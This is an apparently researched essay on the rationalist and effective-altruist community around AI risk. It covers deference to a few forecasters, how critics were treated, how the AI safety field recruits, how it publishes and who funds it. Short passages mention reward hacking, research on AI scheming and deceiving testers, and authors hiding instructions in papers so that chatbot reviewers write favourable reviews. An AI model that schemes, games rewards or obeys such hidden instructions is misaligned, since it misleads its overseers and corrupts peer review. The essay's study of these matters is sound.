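Statisticians can put a number on this problem. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, all equally accurately, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. If r is 0, one person's mistake says nothing about anyone else's. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of the group's average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one person's error. For m independent people it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

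effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and 100/30.7 is about 3.3. Averaging their estimates is therefore about as accurate as averaging three independent ones. 30% of the variance in each person's error is common to everyone, and the other 70% is individual. Averaging a hundred estimates removes nearly all of the individual part but none of the common part.

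| People | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression for experts who state probabilities and notes that it can never exceed 1/r. Recruiting another 900 people with the same blind spots therefore adds almost no information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had called such ceilings "remarkably low".

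Researchers can measure r when they know the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI models on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

Nobody can do the same for forecasts of extinction, because nobody knows the right answer. The r of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the rationalist community's actual r is unknown. We can't infer it from agreement alone, since r describes shared errors and people also agree when they are all correct. There is reason to think that discussion raises r. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites earlier research in which people who saw one another's predictions made more similar ones, which can make the group less accurate.

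### Whose forecasts members rely on

The most direct evidence comes from October 2022, when 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could name three sources, including themselves. Respondents most often named their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other source. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky followed, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them.

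The organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in a single cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Three of the five people named most often therefore belonged to one school of thought. This fits Clarke's suspicion, though the number of people who answered "myself" counts against it.

Both results need some caution because the respondents were volunteers and were not asked how much weight they gave each source. Rationalists admire independent thinking, so some may have overstated how independently they think. One reader of the results admitted that even views they considered their own were strongly influenced by Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years. Respondents also gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers. One of the organisers approved of this, because many researchers had given inconsistent answers and had no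 particular training in forecasting.

Those surveys were less alarming. According to a summary under the EA Forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These figures are older, and experts may have changed their minds since. A participant in the discussion of another post, *Broad Timelines*, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. That milestone comes before the automation of all work, so the two forecasts can both be right. The participant had considered deferring to other experts but thought it would make little difference.

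Yudkowsky was not the main authority on timelines in the 2022 survey, but Garfinkel worried about his effect on beliefs about doom. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought these statements were frightening people more than they should, either directly or through "deference cascades". He thought newcomers were especially vulnerable because they knew the least about the range of views.

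Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's record did not justify special trust. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause extinction by default. In 2001, he thought that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding the key insight and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and Garfinkel thought the following decade had supported Hanson's view. The enormous computing needs of modern AI make the basement scenario less plausible, but they don't settle whether AI systems will eventually speed up their own development.

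Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unflattering examples and that a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. His critics on the forum pointed out that a person can be unusually good at noticing which questions matter and still be overconfident about the answers. Readers could then defer to Yudkowsky on what to think about without adopting his probabilities.

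### What happens to people who disagree

Deference does less harm if critics can speak freely. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career researchers, tested this when they criticised the study of existential risk from within. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. Their main target was what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which draws on transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism. In *Democratizing Risk and EA with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp* (2023), an episode of the podcast Critiques of EA, they argued that this approach dominates the field but does not represent the general public's values.

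Cremer described the reaction in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper went through 28 versions, and more than twenty people reviewed it. Many effective altruists engaged with it carefully, but others tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Some senior scholars said privately that researchers who criticised central figures could lose their EA funding. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Other members thanked them in private but did not want their names connected with the argument. Cremer called for reforms including smaller and more varied funders, protection for whistle-blowers, open records of funding decisions and an end to "glorifying individual thought-leaders".

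The funders' public replies were friendly. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp did not speak for the organisation. MacAskill offered to pay for detailed criticism of EA and longtermism, and the head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, also wanted to fund critics. Several readers blamed the hostility on the paper, which they thought covered too much and asserted more than it proved.

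Cremer admitted that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. The replies suggest that some of those fears were exaggerated. But researchers who expect punishment will keep quiet even if no funder intends to punish them, and friendly replies to two people who spoke up don't show how many others stayed quiet. One commenter said that funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful wrong arguments. A funder who shared the field's mistakes would then suppress corrections to them, so the rule is sensible only for funders who can reliably tell which arguments are wrong.

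Cremer later criticized the movement in an article for Vox, which EA Forum users discussed under the title *How effective altruists ignored risk*. One reader was upset by its accounts of people who felt unable to voice doubts openly, and picked out a line comparing EA to "a weird ideological cartel".

### Deference at the edge of the community

Brennan's interviews show how deference can go wrong in a small, isolated group. The ten interviewees were associated with groups such as the Zizians, Leverage Research (which set out to develop a complete theory of psychology) and Black Lotus (a camp at the Burning Man festival). Several said that Yudkowsky's Sequences provide the raw material for a cult because they seem to promise readers both an art of thinking that will solve their problems and a place in the small elite that shapes humanity's future. Some readers come to the community hoping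 for an authority who will provide both.

According to Brennan, Yudkowsky shows little interest in that role. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages isolation and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Other people were the authorities in these groups. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists distrust ordinary experts and then "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". People who have rejected mainstream opinion and can't work out a better answer alone may be especially keen to find someone who seems to have one.

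The leader of Black Lotus manufactured agreement on a small scale. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he asked several other followers about it. If three said he was wrong and one took his side, he sent that one to talk to the objector. A similar isolation developed at Leverage Research without anyone planning it. Researchers lived, worked and dated within the organisation, and its teams kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier teams could not correct the rest.

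These cases cannot show how the average LessWrong reader forms beliefs. Brennan chose the groups because they had gone wrong, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Brennan also describes groups that turned out well, including Benton House, an early shared house whose residents learned to drive and found programming jobs. In Brennan's account, groups did better when they had practical goals they could visibly fail to meet, a check that is rarely available when forecasting the far future.

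### How far prominent members disagree

The community's prominent members do not even roughly agree on how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, so the whole community does not take its opinions from a few leaders. Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of doom rose from around 50% in the early 2010s to nearly 100% in 2022. Vassar's estimate is far lower, in the tens of percent, but it only covers the period up to 2050, while Yudkowsky's has no end date.

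Members disagree more sharply about remedies. Yudkowsky and MIRI want governments to halt the development of more capable AI. According to The New Atlantis, Yudkowsky called in a *Time* article for global limits enforceable by airstrikes on rogue data centres. Other members work on safety inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. They generally argue that the companies will build these systems anyway, so careful people should be involved and have access to the latest models. Supporters of a halt see this as helping to cause the disaster. One LessWrong commenter recently blamed bad character, rather than bad reasoning, for the decision to work at the labs.

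A third camp thinks its colleagues overstate the risk. Hanson has disputed Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden takeover since their 2008 debate. Garfinkel thinks the early arguments had large gaps, and he has said so without leaving the community. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed him at length about those arguments in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, published the interview on its website.

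### What almost nobody disputes

Members' views on policy differ too widely for them to be a single faction. Some want to bomb illegal data centres, while others work for AI companies. Their views on the nature of the problem vary much less. Garfinkel, one of Yudkowsky's most careful critics, still wrote that misaligned AI plausibly deserves more attention than any other existential risk.

Large differences in p(doom) can also hide agreement among members that AI should come first. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a 99% chance means 7.9 billion. Someone who accepts either number and compares causes by expected deaths will put AI ahead of nearly every other cause.

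Outsiders are more likely to reject that conclusion. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* recalls that several participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Zero is too confident if they meant it literally, though the commenter allows that they may have meant "very low". But someone who believes the risk is negligible would have little reason to join a community organised partly around preventing it.

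Most members share several assumptions that such a person might dispute. They think that machines far more capable than people are possible and could arrive within decades, and that such machines might pursue goals nobody intended. They also think that putting probabilities on unprecedented events can be useful, and most judge actions mainly by their consequences. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp identified another common assumption, that stopping a technology is infeasible or undesirable. The campaign for a halt has since made that assumption a matter of open dispute.

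Agreement inside the community is weak evidence for the remaining assumptions, because people who find them implausible seldom join and those who stop believing them often leave. Even so, the assumptions may well be correct, and members have defended them at length.

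## How did an online conversation become a research field, and how closed is it?

In the early 2000s, someone who wanted to study the dangers of advanced AI had few options beyond posting on a mailing list or trying to join Yudkowsky's institute. Today they can apply to fellowships, research institutes and company safety teams. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues described the field's growth in a 2024 study in the journal First Monday. Ahmed had presented the work in progress at Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, where her collaborators also worked.

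The study treats AI safety as an epistemic culture, meaning a group's shared habits for choosing questions, judging evidence and deciding whom to trust. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an epistemic community, a network whose members share beliefs, methods and goals and whose claims to knowledge influence policy. They examined four areas where this community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

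Their qualitative study describes how these parts fit together but doesn't count how many researchers arrived by each route. It also leaves out AI ethics and other neighbouring fields, so it can't show whether AI safety recruits in an unusual way. Economics and law also have student societies, summer schools and essay prizes.

### How readers become researchers

Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student at an American university. The student joins a group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models, spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums, and eventually notices that one community has shaped most of these decisions.

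*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a report in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fiction, with their decision to join the field. The forums are also the easiest way in. A reader can write a post, get detailed comments from working researchers and build a reputation without a degree or a supervisor. Candidates for membership of the Alignment Forum need the trust of existing members, which they can earn by posting plenty of good alignment work on LessWrong. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough, so someone with strong publications elsewhere may have to start again as a forum contributor.

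Career advice turns an interest in AI risk into a plan to work on it. Advisers such as 80,000 Hours, an organisation affiliated with EA, encourage people to compare jobs by how much good they could do. If AI risk is the most urgent problem and few people work on it, one more person could make a large difference. The same reasoning favours recruiting others. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which anyone who brings in a couple of people like themselves has multiplied their impact. The post objects that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would be left to do research.

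Reading groups have a different weakness. According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, participants may skim the texts and come away believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some notice that they are confused and accept the conclusions anyway. People about to choose a career would then be deferring in the way Clarke worried about.

These recruits use forecasts to judge how much time they have. Forecasting was already common in the field when *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described it. A student who expects human-level AI in thirty years has time to take a doctorate first, while one who expects it in two may see a doctorate as a waste of the remaining time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone with such a short forecast might think, "We can't be standing around writing." If many members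 take their forecasts from a few people, those few also affect how others train and what they publish.

Research papers gave newcomers specific problems to work on, which warnings alone had not done. The worry about machines escaping human control is older than the forums, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds it in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into technical problems. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic.

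"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed five problems, including how to prevent harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Bostrom had imagined a machine that converts everything into paperclips because nobody told it what else to value. Nobody can test that scenario, but a student can test whether a simulated robot breaks things on its way to a goal. An engineer can also work on side effects without having any opinion about human extinction, which made the subject easier for other computer scientists to accept.

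Prize competitions let people without a job in the field try one of its problems, and they let funders find people they don't already know. Some open problems do this without a prize. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to choose from a public list of problems and points them to a collection of computer-checked proofs, where submitted solutions are also checked. A mathematician who has never heard of LessWrong could contribute this way, because the checking program accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it.

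### Training programmes

Newcomers increasingly enter the field through fellowships that pair them with a mentor for a first research project. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), based mainly in Berkeley and London. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to its *Summer 2026*. Partners in summer 2026 included Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026.

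Demand has grown much faster than the number of places. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of admissions for summer 2026, shows how the programme chose among about 2,200 applicants. A language model removed those who clearly fell short and graded the others against set criteria. Then 1,059 people applied to particular mentors. About 120 received offers, roughly one in eighteen of the original applicants, and 108 accepted.

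MATS based half of an applicant's score for the experimental research track on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It then cut the research part by 15% if the applicant's experience was adjacent to the projects they had chosen, and by 40% if it was distant. If two applicants scored 8 out of 10 on everything, but one had directly relevant experience and the other came from a distant field, their totals would be 8.0 and 6.4. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook and welcomes technical researchers new to machine learning. Such people can get in under this formula, but to reach the same total they need higher marks than applicants who already work on similar problems.

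The penalty is for irrelevant experience, though, regardless of whether someone reads LessWrong. MATS also screened applicants centrally for the first time for its Summer 2026 cohort; previously, each research group had reviewed its own. This should help applicants whom no mentor knows, although mentors still make the final rankings. MATS advertises on the EA Forum but has also recruited through an academic mailing list for computational linguists.

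By spring 2026 MATS had 527 alumni, and it reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Some started their own organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow, runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

These figures show that MATS supplies people to the field, but not how many alumni it persuaded to enter. Applicants to a safety fellowship already want to work on safety, and the strongest might have found jobs anyway. A better test would compare the applicants MATS narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

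### Do safety researchers work with outsiders?

A field can recruit widely even if its members work mainly with one another. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure this insularity by looking at who writes papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, most of them general meetings on machine learning or language processing. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

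Each paper's score is the number of safety terms in it divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. About 45% of the papers matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms and 9.5% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. They then linked every pair of co-authors among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

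In this study, 83.1% of links joined two authors of the same kind. This share is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of links were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

The overall figure is higher than either group's because a link between the groups counts once in the overall total but appears in the totals of both groups. The three percentages fit together if, out of every 100 links, 46.9 join two safety researchers, 36.2 join two ethics researchers and 16.9 cross between them:

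- Safety: 46.9 / (46.9 + 16.9) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 36.2 / (36.2 + 16.9) = 68.2%
- Overall: (46.9 + 36.2) / 100 = 83.1%

Of the 100 links, 83 joined authors of the same kind, compared with about 51 if the same people had paired up at random.

The 83.1% figure may not prove insularity. The calculation works only with two groups, yet 51% of the researchers in the network had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to one group. If they left them out, the figure describes only collaborations between specialists.

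The other problem is that authors got their labels from their papers, so co-authors tend to share a label whatever their social habits. If two people write two papers together on hacking image classifiers and publish nothing else, those papers make them both safety researchers, and their collaboration then counts as evidence that safety researchers mostly work with each other. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling can't correct for this overlap because it also breaks the connection between an author's label and the papers behind it. Any two subjects would look somewhat separate on this measure. Showing that safety and ethics are unusually far apart would require repeating the calculation for other pairs, such as computer vision and language processing.

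Roytburg and Miller also looked for authors who connect safety and ethics research. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then calculated the share of chains that ran through the best-connected people. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58.0% of the chains, and the top 5% appeared on 88.1%. The study's abstract gives the second result as 5% of papers carrying more than 85% of the links, but the detailed results are for authors.

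Most of that concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains, and when they rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links, the figure was 77.0%. A few people in any research network have very many co-authors, and the shortest route between two strangers usually runs through one of them. The evidence on distance is a little stronger. Chains of five steps or fewer connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

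The study is even less informative about the rationalist community in particular. Its safety terms include robustness and security, and many researchers in those areas have no connection with LessWrong or EA. It also covers only academic conferences, excluding the preprints (papers put online before peer review) and forum posts where much of the community's own work appears.

### Why many safety researchers skip journals

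*AI Development for the Public Interest* noted that in 2021 the field had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at larger meetings. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Researchers have to submit their work to reviewers from the wider field or publish it themselves, and many self-publish.

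David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. According to his 2023 LessWrong post, which Transformer summarises, they tended to give three answers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first answer is the most worrying, because people who talk only to colleagues cannot know which outsiders could have told them something useful.

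Researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, ignore the academic literature and "reinvent" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for this work misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that academics were taking up the subject partly because students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to fund. A small community can therefore spread its preferences into academia without first persuading reviewers.

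Personal acquaintance plays a large part in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he was choosing people for a new team, taking someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Most employers would recognise this, but the effect is stronger in a small field whose members live in the same few places. Transformer's report describes safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area whose close friends, colleagues and partners all work in the same offices or at frontier labs.

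Academics also kept their distance. Krueger says most of them considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently, and Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some claims made there had convinced established researchers that its users were very confident and knew very little. Both sides therefore had a reason to avoid each other, since safety researchers expected academics to dismiss them and academics judged the field by its blog posts.

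Commercial secrecy, for which the rationalists are not to blame, adds to the isolation. Around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers.

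Outside checking seems to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. The study was a pilot coded by one person, and the true rate of outside checking could be as high as 28%. It also had no comparison group, and other machine-learning papers might do no better, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself when nobody has had time to attempt one.

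### The comparison with ape-language research

Researchers made a more specific criticism in a 2025 paper about "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compared research on scheming with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes. Some of the scientists who taught chimpanzees to sign reported that the animals could combine signs into sentences. Sceptics who studied recordings of the sessions concluded that the chimpanzees were often copying their trainers. The scientists had not lied, but they were attached to their animals, hoped for a result and read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

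The paper argues that scheming research runs the same risk. Its researchers sincerely worry about powerful AI, so they may be too ready to interpret odd behaviour as rebellion. In a passage quoted by Transformer, the paper says that most scheming papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close-knit community that already expected very capable AI soon. When a model deceives a tester, readers may interpret the behaviour as evidence of a hidden plan or as playing a role that the model's instructions suggested. If the authors, informal reviewers and readers all favour the first interpretation, perhaps nobody will test the second.

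This argument explains how errors could survive, but it does not establish that any particular result is wrong. The critics wanted stricter standards because they took the danger of scheming seriously. AI tests are often easier to repeat than the chimpanzee experiments, since few laboratories could raise a chimpanzee for years. A sceptic can often rerun a published AI test within days if the model is available and the researchers release their instructions, though this is harder when a company restricts access to its model.

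A company that sells a model can be biased in the opposite direction, because it has a financial reason to interpret the same odd behaviour as harmless. It is better to have people with different expectations examine the same evidence than to replace worried researchers with commercial ones, who would not be neutral either.

### Is peer review worth the wait?

Defenders of the field's habits point first to speed. Hobbhahn says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A warning about a model's behaviour is of little use if it appears after the company has replaced the model. A forum post can get detailed criticism within days, and anyone can read it for free.

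They can also argue that formal peer review in computer science works badly. The work is unpaid and difficult, and overloaded reviewers increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, extended its ethics policy to condemn the practice. It also forbade authors to retaliate by hiding instructions in their papers for chatbots to write favourable reviews. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post preprints, so safety researchers who skip journals are behaving much like the rest of their discipline. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins.

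Both replies are good reasons to publish early but weaker reasons never to submit a paper, since a researcher can post a preprint and send it to a conference the next day. The speed of AI also doesn't explain why people would avoid talking to anyone outside their own circle. Forum comments can be quicker and more careful than a tired reviewer's report, but they come largely from readers who already share the author's assumptions, so an anonymous reviewer who thinks the whole subject is silly may be more useful.

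The separation may also be shrinking as universities take an interest. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and computer science departments that once ignored the subject now work on it. *Math for AI safety* directs mathematicians to the mentoring programmes MATS and SPAR, and to a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. New academics will bring different habits and contacts, though many will enter through programmes that the community built and EA-aligned donors fund.

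### Safety research outside the community

Whether the field is closed depends on how much of it one counts. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked for safety research without starting from the people associated with the rationalists. They searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following citations from eleven influential works. After reading the 2,783 candidates, they kept 383 whose stated purpose included making AI safe and whose methods applied beyond a single industry.

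The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier that fails when an image is slightly corrupted. Other papers covered systems that people cannot monitor or understand, badly specified goals, and deliberate attacks. The rarest of the eight categories was "undesirable behaviour". Its best-known examples concern whether an AI would let people correct it and what would happen if it could rewrite its own code, questions close to those that Yudkowsky and MIRI made famous. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that most of this research continues an older engineering tradition of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe.

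Their search terms partly explain the result. A search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness, some by people who may never have described themselves as safety researchers. The review also ended in November 2023 and excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which its authors acknowledge are central to discussion in some communities. It shows that there is a large body of safety research in the wide sense of the term, but not how much of the narrower work on catastrophic risk comes from rationalists and effective altruists.

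For their later study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 safety organisations and other researchers, including MIRI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. Catastrophic risk and attacks on models came up far more in the safety papers, and injustice and discrimination in the ethics papers. But both sets of papers covered unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their titles and abstracts also grew more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers moved towards the ethics papers. AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may explain some of this.

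This convergence is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's finding that the two groups rarely write together. Researchers can come to the same problem separately, and may both solve it if they do not read each other's work.

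## Who pays for AI safety work, and how few are they?

A handful of donors pay for most AI safety work outside companies and governments. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest grantmaker, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

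The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what each main philanthropic funder gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Many are best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice because funders sometimes give through one another.

| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
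| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
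| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| AISTOF | Several donors who pool their money | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors on an open platform | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | A training organisation | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donors to a fund that began at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 554 | 1,793 |

The bulletin has only one annual figure each for AISTOF and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table uses those figures for both years. Coefficient accounts for $400 million of the $554 million total in 2025, or 72%. With Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, the total is $505 million and its share is 70%. In 2026 its share should fall to 56% ($1,000 million of $1,793 million), even though its spending more than doubles, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster.

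The bulletin leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. Most of the institute's wealth came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021. If the institute had given $50 million in 2025, Coefficient's share would have been 66%.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding up the squares, and dividing 1 by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. It is 1.8 for the eight funders active in 2025 and 2.7 for the eleven expected in 2026.

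Some of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that these donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. If the same proportion held for AI, the couple supplied a little under 60% of the field's philanthropic money. New funders do not always bring new donors. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026, gets its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, who were already paying for much of the field.

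### What labs and governments add

Frontier labs and governments also pay for safety work, which lowers Coefficient's share of total funding. No reliable public total exists for their spending, so this table shows what Coefficient's share would be if they spent different amounts.

| Spending by labs and governments | Coefficient's share in 2025 | Coefficient's share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 72% | 56% |
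| $250 million | 50% | 49% |
| $500 million | 38% | 44% |
| $1 billion | 26% | 36% |

The true figure is probably in the lower rows. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, writes in his letter that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. Counting 250 such people at an average cost of $1 million each would bring Coefficient's share of the 2025 total below half, even without including computing costs or government money.

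The share of all spending is the better guide to influence over the whole field. But researchers who want to stay independent of the labs can't take lab salaries, and Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. For those researchers, the relevant share is much closer to the 72%.

### How the funders choose

Coefficient usually finds projects through its staff's own research, but it also invites applications on particular subjects. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Quick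 decisions suit people who think time is short, but they leave large sums to the judgement of very few people.

Tallinn's fund spreads the judgement among more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how twelve recommenders divided $34.3 million. Each recommender estimated how useful it would be to give each applicant more money, a value that normally falls as the grant grows. Tallinn made similar estimates about giving each recommender more money to allocate. Software combined these estimates, and Tallinn could adjust the results. About 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The fund planned a round of $20 million to $40 million for 2026.

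The recommenders included community figures such as Soares and Mowshowitz, but also Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, who have studied safety research outside the community. They worked in three groups that often disagreed. PIBBSS, an organisation that studies intelligence in biological and social systems, got $12,000 from the main group and just over $1 million from another. It would probably have received very little if the main group had controlled the whole budget.

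Longview mostly designs giving strategies for major philanthropists and recommends grants to them, but it also runs its own funds. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" decide on grants independently and in public, sometimes within days. Both give applicants more places to seek funding, although together they moved only about a sixth as much money as Coefficient in 2025.

### Influence without instructions

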